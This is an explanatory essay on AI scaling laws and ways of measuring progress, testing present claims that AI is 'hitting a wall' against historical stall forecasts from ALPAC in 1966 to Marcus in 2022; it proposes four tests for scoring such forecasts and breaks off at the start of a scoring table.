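# Present claims that AI scaling is hitting a wall, tested against past forecasts of a stall

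## How AI models are scaled, and what a stall would look like

Scaling an AI model means improving it chiefly by increasing the number of adjustable values it has, the amount of text it learns from, and the amount of computation used to train it. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude owe much of their ability to scaling. Developers like this approach because results have followed smooth curves, so a company can estimate from small, cheap experiments what a large, expensive one will achieve.

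A stall forecast is a prediction that AI capability will stop improving, or improve much more slowly, for years. People have made such forecasts since the 1960s, before developers began scaling AI models. Many current ones are wall claims (from the phrase "hitting a wall"), which attribute the predicted stall to a limit on one input to scaling, such as data, compute or electric power. Judging a wall claim requires knowing what each input does in making a model and which measurement would change if that input ran short.

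### From raw text to a working model

A language model is a network of parameters, which are numbers that start at random values and are adjusted during training. Training now usually begins with pretraining and continues with reinforcement learning, as it did for MAI-Thinking-1, a model that solves problems in science, mathematics and programming (Microsoft AI, 2026).

For pretraining, engineers gather a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and moves on. Pretraining uses up text, time on specialised chips, electricity, and a great deal of money. At this stage, Microsoft AI focused on repeatedly improving the model's design and data. It also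 chose to train from scratch instead of having the model imitate a stronger model's outputs. Imitation is faster, but the company believes it produces a model that is harder to steer.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks that a program can grade, such as solving an equation with a known answer or writing software that must pass a set of tests. Training then makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. RL depends less on raw text than on a supply of graded tasks, each with an environment to work in and a reliable checker. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has thousands of these environments and has evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. RL also takes compute, because the model must write out each attempt before it can be graded. Microsoft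 AI designed its RL stage for "log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps. In such a climb, the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each equal gain takes a multiple of the steps that the last one took.

Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it answers. It grows with the number of parameters and with the length of the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, and using more of it improves performance. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) let models try the same programming problems many times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed. The pass rate rose predictably with the number of attempts, and extra attempts helped more when the model had been trained with more compute.

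In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness, the software around the model, lets it apply that knowledge. Progress in one of these can therefore make up for a lack of progress in another, which is a large part of why people disagree about whether AI has stalled.

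### Loss, and the law it follows

Success in pretraining is measured by the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting each token of a long text. Researchers also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Given the first three words of Raschka's example sentence, "I really like chocolate", a model might assign "chocolate" a probability of 10%. The error on that token would then be the negative natural logarithm of 0.1, or about 2.3. At 50% it would be about 0.69, and at 100% it would be zero. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero on ordinary text, because people finish a sentence like "I really like" in many different ways.

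In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked out how loss depends on the size of a run. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the loss added because the model has a finite size, so it would fall short of the ideal even with perfect training. The term with D is the loss added because the model was trained on a finite sample of text for a finite number of steps.

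Because the penalties add up, reducing only one of them soon brings little improvement. In 2022 this was happening across the industry. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and the Megatron-Turing model 530 billion, yet each was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. If developers had kept adding parameters but not data, loss would have levelled off near E plus the unchanged data penalty, and an observer could easily have mistaken this for the end of scaling. Hoffmann and colleagues instead used the same amount of compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

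Training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For Chinchilla, that is about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", the paper that introduced Chinchilla, concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate to make the best use of a compute budget. A model with twice the parameters should therefore be trained on about twice the tokens, which takes about four times the compute.

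This is also why improvement gets dearer all the time with nothing broken. Suppose for round numbers that both exponents, α and β, are 0.3. Since 10 to the power 0.3 is about 2, halving the model-size penalty takes ten times the parameters, and halving the data penalty takes ten times the tokens. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it must rise a hundredfold. The next halving takes another hundredfold and removes only half as much loss as the one before. In general, along the best split,

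$$L - E \;\propto\; C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

where C is compute. The estimates in the paper give a feel for the quantities. A 10-billion-parameter model is the right choice for a budget of about 1.2 × 10²² operations and wants 205 billion tokens. For a model with a trillion parameters the budget is some ten thousand times larger and the text runs to 21 trillion tokens.

The formula is an empirical fit, and it is fairly fragile at large scale. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, and they noticed that the relation between compute and the best model size bends slightly at high budgets. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed their data, questions the confidence intervals they gave for the fitted constants. The doubt is understandable, because for the exponent that links the best model size to compute,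 this fitting method gave 0.46, with a range of only 0.454 to 0.455. Small errors in an exponent grow large over several powers of ten, so a big run that misses its predicted loss may only show that the constants were slightly off.

Developers also don't always want the lowest loss for their training budget. The usual rule of thumb from the Chinchilla work is about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for training loss at a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use will often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends, accepting a somewhat worse loss to save money on every answer.

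### Five things that "hitting a wall" can mean

People who use the phrase may have any of these in mind:

1. Loss stops falling.
2. Loss still falls, but more slowly than the scaling law predicts.
3. Loss falls as predicted, but useful skill does not follow.
4. Skill improves, but the improvement costs more than it is worth.
5. A developer can no longer buy more of some input.

The first two are the easiest to confuse with ordinary scaling. The formula predicts that each tenfold increase in compute will reduce loss by less than the one before. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a very short blog note, rightly argues that "diminishing returns" should mean results worse than an extrapolation of the known power laws. To show that, someone has to state the prediction, including its constants, and then train a larger model by the same recipe. A disappointing product launch cannot show it, because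 the public seldom knows the model's size, training text or loss.

A model's capabilities can improve while its loss stays flat, so someone tracking only loss could mistake progress for a stall. The clearest case comes from an exchange in late 2026 between two chief scientists, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, over whether loss could serve as a shared limit on AI development. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on RL at all. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss, yet they scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. Lorica (2026) credits much of the gain to RL in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

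Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* reports a statistical version of the same finding for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. With the base model's loss held fixed, their general capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval, 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, and it would be rash to assume it does, because the estimate comes from a period when developers could also improve pretraining. Still, it suggests that progress would slow a good deal, but not stop, if loss stopped falling.

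Comparing models that were trained differently can also lead to the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that skill isn't improving as loss falls. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 on the same index. However, o3 had gone through heavy RL for reasoning and GPT-4.5 had not. GPT-4o, which also lacked that training, is a fairer comparison. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher.

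Controlled experiments are a better test of whether skill follows loss. Krajewski and colleagues ran 130, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and found that accuracy on twelve common benchmarks followed a simple curve as training compute increased. They used the smaller runs to predict the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times the compute, and were off by about two percentage points on average. So skill did follow loss on familiar tests at modest scale. These benchmarks cover school science, common sense, arithmetic and short programs, which leaves open how well the relation holds for tasks like a week of independent research.

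The scaling law does not include prices, so a run could reach its predicted loss and produce a more skilful model, yet still be unprofitable if users would not pay for the improvement. A company may also release a small, cheap model with no better loss than its predecessor because it valued low running costs more than a lower loss. A release made for that reason is not evidence that a lower loss was out of reach.

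A shortage of inputs that nobody can buy may not show up on any curve until it starts to limit scaling. Past losses can fit the formula perfectly while the stock of unused text runs down or the queue for a grid connection lengthens. If D can no longer grow, loss flattens out above E. On a chart, this looks much like reaching E itself, the limit of how well any model can predict text, but more text would lower the loss again. The formula offers limited guidance on repeating old text, since Hoffmann and colleagues trained all their models on less than one full pass through the data.

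### Instruments that would register a stall

Loss on held-out text, which is text excluded from training, is the most direct measure of pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should adopt it as a common measure, and published OpenAI's own record as a first step. Loss changes smoothly and doesn't reach a ceiling the way exam scores do when a model answers every question correctly. But it doesn't capture the effects of RL, and it depends on both the text and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer that makes longer pieces raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the whole text equally well. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. OpenAI measured loss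 on a fixed sample of its own code, where it fell about seven times faster from early 2026 than before, as Cotra and Denain (2026) describe in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Anthropic uses its own code, so only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared. If passages of the test text have leaked into the training data, a low loss also partly reflects memorization.

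Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, measure skill more directly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that models reach the top and the score can no longer show improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The next model can gain two points at most, however much better it is. A chart of scores on that benchmark will therefore climb steeply and then level off, whether AI progress is stalling or speeding up.

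The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to get round this. It combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, as Epoch AI explains, using the models that took several of them to work out which are harder. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability c, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s, which are linked by

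$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(c-d)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model should score 25% on it at a capability of 140, 72% at 150, about 98% at 165 and 99.8% at 175. A ten-point gain in capability therefore adds 47 percentage points to the score between 140 and 150, but less than two between 165 and 175.

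The index delays saturation but still needs new, harder tests. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored above 90% on nearly every test could not be included. The size of a point also depends partly on the method, which assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others. The index is therefore good evidence of which of two models is stronger, but weaker evidence that progress has slowed by a given fraction. This limits any trend drawn from it, including Epoch AI's finding that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

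METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently of their developers, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes means that it has about an even chance on tasks that take a competent person nearly five hours, not that it can work for that long. David Rein, who works on the measure at METR, explained in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that METR times people with suitable expertise on the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts, or estimates the time if it has no attempts to use. The easiest tasks, such as "which of these files probably contains a password?", take seconds. One of the hardest, repairing a neural network whose internal word codes someone has scrambled, takes an engineer about eight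 hours.

Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or security, partly because a program can check the results, so a horizon of several hours in programming may not carry over to law or nursing. The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected that people who can solve a simple differential equation may do so as quickly as everyone else multiplies two-digit numbers. Rein agreed that the measure ignores expertise but said this was deliberate, because models could already answer questions that few people could, yet failed at longer tasks that most people manage.

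The horizon can saturate too. In September 2025 the longest tasks in the set took people about ten hours, and the set cannot be used to measure the horizon of a model that completes nearly all of them. An ordinary chart can also hide a slowdown, because any quantity that keeps doubling curves upward on it. Horizons had doubled about every seven months over the preceding five or six years. If the doubling time stretched to fourteen months, the line would still curve upward and look like acceleration. Epoch AI plots the logarithm of the horizon instead, so steady doubling gives a straight line and a slowdown bends it.

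## Past forecasts of an AI stall and what happened

None of these instruments existed when people first forecast a stall in AI. The early forecasters relied on prices, reading tests, proofs and their own judgement, and some of them were advising the research's funders. That makes part of the record hard to interpret, because if a funder drops a line of research after an adviser predicts it will fail, nobody learns what it would have produced.

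### Machine translation, 1966

By the mid-1960s the US government had spent about $20 million over ten years on machine translation and related work, mainly to translate Russian scientific papers. Three sponsors, the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, sought advice from a committee called ALPAC on what to support next. Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", meaning a program that turns foreign text into useful English without a person translating or editing anything.

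The committee had data on the quality and cost of machine translation. People who read unedited machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editors could correct the output, but a Georgetown University project found after eight years that its edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translations. The US Air Force paid about $36 per thousand Russian words for edited machine translation and $33 for contract translators. A government service that used freelancers charged $16 per thousand English words. It had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month, so there was no shortage of translators.

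To explain the underlying cause, ALPAC cited Victor Yngve, a machine translation researcher at MIT, who wrote that the work had run into a "semantic barrier" because a program would have to understand a text to translate it adequately. The samples in the report are consistent with his explanation. One program, translating a list of plant seeds, printed "onion/bow" for a Russian word that can mean either and left the reader to choose. The committee also reprinted sentences from a 1954 demonstration that read better than the output of ten years later, but the demonstration had used simple or selected text, while the later programs were given ordinary scientific prose.

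ALPAC set no date. It thought a sudden breakthrough very unlikely but did not rule one out, and Yngve was convinced that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible, though nobody could say when. The committee wanted research to continue and endorsed spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. It also favoured machine aids for human translators, such as automatic glossaries.

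Most of the funding for machine translation still disappeared. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, counted only a few American institutions with projects, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA, and thought the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Some work continued, including at Wayne State University, according to the translation company Pangeanic. Good automatic translation of general text came decades later, from programs that learned from large collections of translated documents. ALPAC was therefore right about the hand-built systems it reviewed, over any period that a sponsor in 1966 would have planned for. It is impossible to say how much the cuts delayed later progress.

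### What Minsky and Papert proved

The perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, answers yes-or-no questions about an input such as a pattern of dots. Each of its features examines some of the dots and outputs 0 or 1. The machine multiplies each output by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\varphi_i(x) > \theta$$

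Here φ is a feature, w is its weight and θ is the threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT asked which patterns such a machine could recognise with some choice of weights. They thought it was too early for a general theory and preferred to understand a few well-chosen cases thoroughly.

Their answer depends on what they called the order of a perceptron, which is the largest number of inputs that any one feature may examine. A perceptron of order 1, whose features each examine only one input, cannot detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. When both are off, the total is zero and the output must be no, so the threshold θ is at least zero. Either input alone must produce a yes, so each weight is greater than θ. The two weights together then also exceed θ, so the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on.

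The general result concerns parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs is on. The university course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* state that parity on n inputs requires order n, meaning that at least one feature has to examine every input at once. Parity does not depend on which inputs are on, only on how many, so the weights can be averaged over every rearrangement of the inputs without changing any answer. The total then depends only on m, the number of inputs that are on, and for a machine of order k it is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. To compute parity, that polynomial has to cross the threshold n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least n. Minsky and Papert also showed that no machine of fixed order can tell whether figures of every size are in one piece.

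No later discovery has overturned these theorems. In a comment posted online under his name, Minsky complained that critics who cited backpropagation, the method that now trains networks with many layers, had not read the book. Most of the book is about whether suitable weights exist, and a better training method cannot find weights that don't exist.

A network with an extra layer can solve the two-input problem above with two intermediate units, one that detects "at least one on" and another that detects "both on". The theorems therefore do not show that networks with more layers are useless, and Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers added power. They doubted whether anything interesting could be proved about such machines or how they learn. They called this "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and invited others to confirm or reject it. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*,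 calls it the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That is harsh, given that Minsky and Papert labelled it as intuition, but the intuition was badly wrong about where the field would go.

Neural network researchers struggled to raise money in the 1970s and early 1980s, and interest revived on a large scale only in the mid-1980s. *Perceptrons* gets much of the blame. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that the "official" reading of the debate, on which neural networks had to be abandoned, owed more to the rise of symbolic AI than to the book's results. Symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules, was then establishing itself as the field's legitimate approach. In his account, researchers at the time could and did read the same results differently. So the stall was real, but it is poor evidence that the limits proved in the book caused it.

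### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Symbolic AI soon drew criticism too, from James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician outside the field. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him for a personal view of AI to help it judge grant applications. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished in July 1972. His survey appeared the next year, with replies, in what is now called the *Lighthill Report* (1973).

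Lighthill divided AI research into three areas. He saw respectable but disappointing progress in two of them, advanced automation and computer models of the brain and nervous system. He was scathing about the third, which was meant to connect the other two. He called it "building robots", and it included programs for general problem-solving. He thought its methods worked only where programmers had supplied a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow problem.

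He identified the combinatorial explosion as the general cause. As a store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its elements grows far faster. Suppose a program proves results by finding the right chain of five facts, and can test a thousand chains a second. With 10 facts to choose from at each step, there are 100,000 chains, and the search takes under two minutes. With 100 facts, there are 10 billion chains, and it takes nearly four months. With 1,000 facts, it takes about 32,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster would cut that to 32 years, but adding a sixth fact to the chain would raise it to 32,000 years again.

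Rules of thumb can make such a program practical. If they leave only five plausible facts at each step, there are 3,125 chains and the search takes about three seconds. Lighthill accepted this and saw it as a setback for the stronger claims of AI, because people had supplied the rules of thumb.

Lighthill looked 25 years ahead and declined to speculate beyond the end of the century. He expected the field to split in that time, with the useful parts joining engineering on one side and psychology and neurobiology on the other. He also thought highly general systems with a large store of knowledge were unrealistic within that period, and none had appeared by 2000. He was right, too, to resist the excitement over SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for conversing about toy blocks on a table. He did not expect its methods to extend to a much wider world. Winograd later said that the famous conversation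 had been carefully scripted and that the program never worked reliably, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

Some of Lighthill's specific judgements fared worse. He described handwriting recognition as "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. He also reported that chess programs played like good club amateurs and lost easily to masters. In 1997, at the very end of the 25 years his forecast covered, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It worked largely as he had described, using a fast machine to search ahead and score positions by criteria that people had helped to design.

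Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied in the same volume that the disputed work was basic research aimed at discovering what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, noted in a review of the survey that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and referred to no specific papers. He also objected that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. That is a fair complaint about the novelty of Lighthill's point, but it does not show that researchers had solved the problem.

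British institutions lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Many accounts go further and describe a worldwide "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest, from 1974 to 1980. Haigh disputes this in an earlier Communications of the ACM column, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*. In the United States, Congress had restricted the Pentagon's research agency to projects with a military purpose, for reasons that had little to do with Lighthill. Membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. This growth makes it hard to maintain that the whole field shrank, but membership figures do not measure what programs could do, so they cannot rule out a stall in capability.

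### The warning of 1984

In the early 1980s companies rushed to buy expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The leading example was XCON, also called R1, which configured orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

Roger Schank warned the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence that the 1980s AI boom would end badly, according to the transcript published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Popular histories also credit Marvin Minsky with this warning, but he was not on the panel. The panel's chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a worst case in which, five years later, the Pentagon's autonomous vehicles had failed, Japan had given up its Fifth Generation computer project,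 every start-up had collapsed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He immediately added that he did not think this, or even a milder version, very likely.

Schank, also at Yale, was gloomier, though he gave no date. He said large companies were setting up AI groups, often staffed by people who had done little more than read a book on the subject. He predicted that these groups would produce less than their employers expected. Company presidents would then complain to senior people in the Defense Department that they had spent millions and got nothing, which would put government money at risk too. He said the technology might be sound but take more years than anyone had planned for.

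The other panelists mostly disagreed. John McDermott, the designer of XCON, saw no reason for disappointed customers to walk away, because they would just become better informed. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, predicted a shakeout fairly soon among the makers of AI machines and expert systems, but thought that government funding would hold and probably rise. An audience member asked which expert systems other than XCON were operating successfully. McDermott listed several, but admitted that he did not know how much the ones outside DEC were used or what they saved.

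Events came close to the scenario that Drew McDermott had thought unlikely. Contrary to Ohlander's forecast about funding, DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money towards high-performance numerical work. His forecast about the companies was correct, as the market for specialised AI workstations collapsed in the same year, when cheaper general-purpose machines caught up.

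Haigh attributes the failure of expert systems mainly to upkeep. Firms that had bought software to replace scarce experts found they had to hire other scarce experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems and their rules, an expense few other companies could afford. Schank had foreseen a similar disappointment, but he stressed poorly trained staff more than the cost of keeping a working system up to date. Even then, speech recognition and some other lines of work kept improving, and AI publications and funding rose in South Korea.

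### Dreyfus on the limits of rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began arguing in 1965 that symbolic AI would stall. His RAND Corporation paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* described a pattern of quick success on simple problems, followed by stagnation when researchers tried the same methods on harder ones. He suggested that calling the early successes progress towards human intelligence was like crediting the first man to climb a tree with progress towards the moon.

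Dreyfus developed his explanation in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people don't find their way around the world by applying rules to lists of facts. They see at once what matters in a situation, and the rest stays in the background. A program that works by explicit rules needs more rules to determine what is relevant, and then still more to determine when to apply those. Dreyfus did not say when the research would stop advancing, and he expected machines to manage tasks that are simple and fully formal.

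Dreyfus's critique has held up well as an account of symbolic AI. Programmers never succeeded in writing down enough common sense, and expert systems made absurd mistakes on inputs slightly outside their rules. His comments on chess held up less well. In 1965 he had stressed how weak the existing programs were, and two years later MIT's Mac Hack beat him. Dreyfus replied that he had only described the programs of 1965 and had never called a chess-playing machine impossible. That is a reasonable defence of his wording, but his readers had taken the weakness of those programs as a sign of AI's limits, and it turned out to be a poor one.

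Neural networks were harder for Dreyfus to argue against, because they learn from examples and need no list of rules. In the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he accepted that much of his original argument did not apply to them, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do without something like a human body and human needs. Language models have neither, but they now translate, summarise and discuss stories, the tasks he had thought machines were least likely to manage.

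### Forecasts about deep learning

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took over much of AI after 2012, and forecasts that it would stall soon followed. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested that it might be approaching a wall. He listed ten weaknesses, including that it needed enormous amounts of data, transferred poorly to new situations, could not reliably tell cause from correlation, and gave answers that people could not fully trust. He did not want researchers to abandon deep learning, but argued that general intelligence would require combining it with other techniques, especially symbolic ones.

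In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson, Kristjan Greenewald and colleagues collected results from over a thousand papers in fields such as image recognition and translation, and estimated how much computation each improvement had needed. In a 2021 follow-up article, they estimated that the computation required grows with about the ninth power of the improvement in performance, so halving the error rate takes 2⁹, or 512, times as much computation. They calculated that reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, would cost about $100 billion.

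The paper concluded that progress *along current lines* was becoming unaffordable, so further progress would need much more efficient methods. People who quote it tend to drop the condition "along current lines". Developers then found better methods (Chinchilla, for example, improved on Gopher with the same compute), and at the same time investors proved willing to pay for far larger training runs than had seemed plausible in 2020. The paper was right that the existing methods were wasteful, but it gave little basis for judging how quickly better ones would arrive. On ImageNet itself, a Google model had brought the error rate down to 9% by 2022 for a tiny fraction of the projected cost.

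In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University published *AI and Compute*. They started from an OpenAI estimate that the computation used in record-setting training runs had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. At that rate, computation grows about 200,000-fold in five years, so a $10 million training run would become a $2 trillion one if the price of computing stayed the same. Lohn and Musser argued that even if prices fell, the cost, the supply of chips and the difficulty of making so many chips work together would soon break the trend. They concluded that the next decade of progress could not come from more computation alone, and recommended more attention to algorithms and skilled people.

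The trend did break. Epoch AI later estimated that frontier training runs were growing by four to five times a year, compared with more than eleven times on the old trend. Capability kept improving, which does not contradict Lohn and Musser's paper. They forecast slower growth in one input and did not claim that AI would stop improving, so readers who took the paper as a forecast of a stall misread it.

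Marcus went further in March 2022, in a *Nautilus* magazine essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that scaling laws are observations about predicting words, that they might not last, and that they never measured comprehension or truthfulness. He also said that diminishing returns might already have set in. He again recommended hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods and again gave no date.

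OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and it was clearly more capable than its predecessors, so the title was wrong if taken literally. The length of task that models could complete kept doubling, and Epoch AI's index rose faster once reasoning models appeared. The complaint about reliability has held up much better, since far more capable models still state falsehoods with confidence.

Marcus has defended the essay several times. On its second anniversary he wrote that the same basic problems remained, and he treated the November 2024 reports of slowing returns as confirmation. In 2025 he added that systems such as o3, which can write and run computer code while working on a problem, were in effect the hybrids he had been asking for. He has a point, because running code is a symbolic operation and makes models more accurate. But this supports his advice about method more than his prediction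 of a wall, since the companies added a tool to the networks they already had and continued to make progress.

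## Four tests for a stall forecast

Marcus can still defend his 2022 essay partly because it gave no date and was not entirely clear about what would stall. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he said it was "about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). GPT-4 disproved the essay's title but could not disprove the claim about AGI.

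Four tests help establish what a stall forecast claimed, so that it can be judged. Each is based on a feature that might distinguish accurate forecasts from failed ones: whether the forecast names a mechanism, how much of AI it covers, whether it gives a date, and whether it accounts for what AI systems cost and earn in use. The tests are neither established nor validated, and another reader could reasonably change some of the scores.

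| Test | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named mechanism | Gives no cause | Gives a cause, but no measurable quantity or no argument about substitutes | Gives a measurable cause and argues that nothing could replace the scarce input in time |
| Paradigm scope | Covers AI as a whole | Covers several methods or a broad goal | Covers one method, input or task |
| Timing precision | Gives no date or threshold | Gives a rough period | Gives a date or number that could prove it wrong |
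| Deployment economics | Ignores costs, customers and returns | Mentions them without comparing figures | Compares a system's cost with what users pay or with the price of an alternative |

### What each test measures

Lighthill's combinatorial explosion scores 2 for mechanism, because anyone can calculate how many combinations a program must search. He also explained why he thought neither faster computers nor rules of thumb would be enough to overcome the problem. Minsky and Papert's judgement that extra layers would not overcome the perceptron's limits scores 0, because they offered it as intuition. Their theorems identified a measurable limit, but only for the machine without those layers.

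The question about substitutes matters because a shortage stops progress only if nothing else can do the same job. Thompson and colleagues left room for better methods, and better methods arrived. Such advances are hard to rule out beforehand. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) distinguishes "grind", where enough work and money will reliably reach a goal, from "insight", where someone must have an unexpected idea. People can predict grind fairly well, but not insight. The paper's example of a problem needing insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had then gone unproved for more than a century. A forecaster who says that nothing will replace a scarce input is predicting that no such insight will come, so a score of 2 requires good reasons but not proof.

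For scope, ALPAC scores 2 because it covered a single task, translation without human help. Filip Piekniewski's *AI winter is well on its way* (2018) scores 0 because it started from the disappointments of deep learning and forecast a winter for the whole field.

The abstract of *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) divides intelligent activity into four areas and states that significant progress in two of them must await "computers of an entirely different sort". Taken literally, this claim covers every digital computer, and language models have refuted it. But Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, points out that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with explicit rules. On that reading, Dreyfus was largely right. His forecast gets a scope score of 1 and counts as accurate, though both decisions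 are open to dispute.

Lighthill scores 2 for timing because he did not expect highly general systems before the end of the century, and Marcus's 2022 essay scores 0. A more recent blog post, *The prospect of an AI winter*, gives an exact forecast in reply to William Eden, who expected a winter because of hardware limits and poor profits. The post puts the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5% and defines a winter as a fall of at least half in annual global AI investment. Anyone will be able to check in 2030 whether investment fell that far, but this measures funding rather than what AI can do.

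A date makes a forecast easier to check, but not more likely to be true. "AI will stall by 2030" cannot be more probable than "AI will stall at some point". Optimists have given precise dates too. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994. Timing still belongs among the tests because people, including the forecaster, can eventually learn from a dated forecast. Armstrong and colleagues count a willingness to make unambiguous, falsifiable predictions as a good sign in an expert, and they note that experts perform much worse without feedback.

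ALPAC scores 2 for economics because it compared the price of edited machine translation with what human translators charged. Dreyfus scores 0 because he argued about what machines could do, regardless of cost. The test is included because a system can work and still cost more to maintain than it is worth, as many companies found with expert systems.

### The past cases scored

| Forecast and subject | Mechanism | Scope | Timing | Economics | Outcome |
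|---|---|---|---|---|---|
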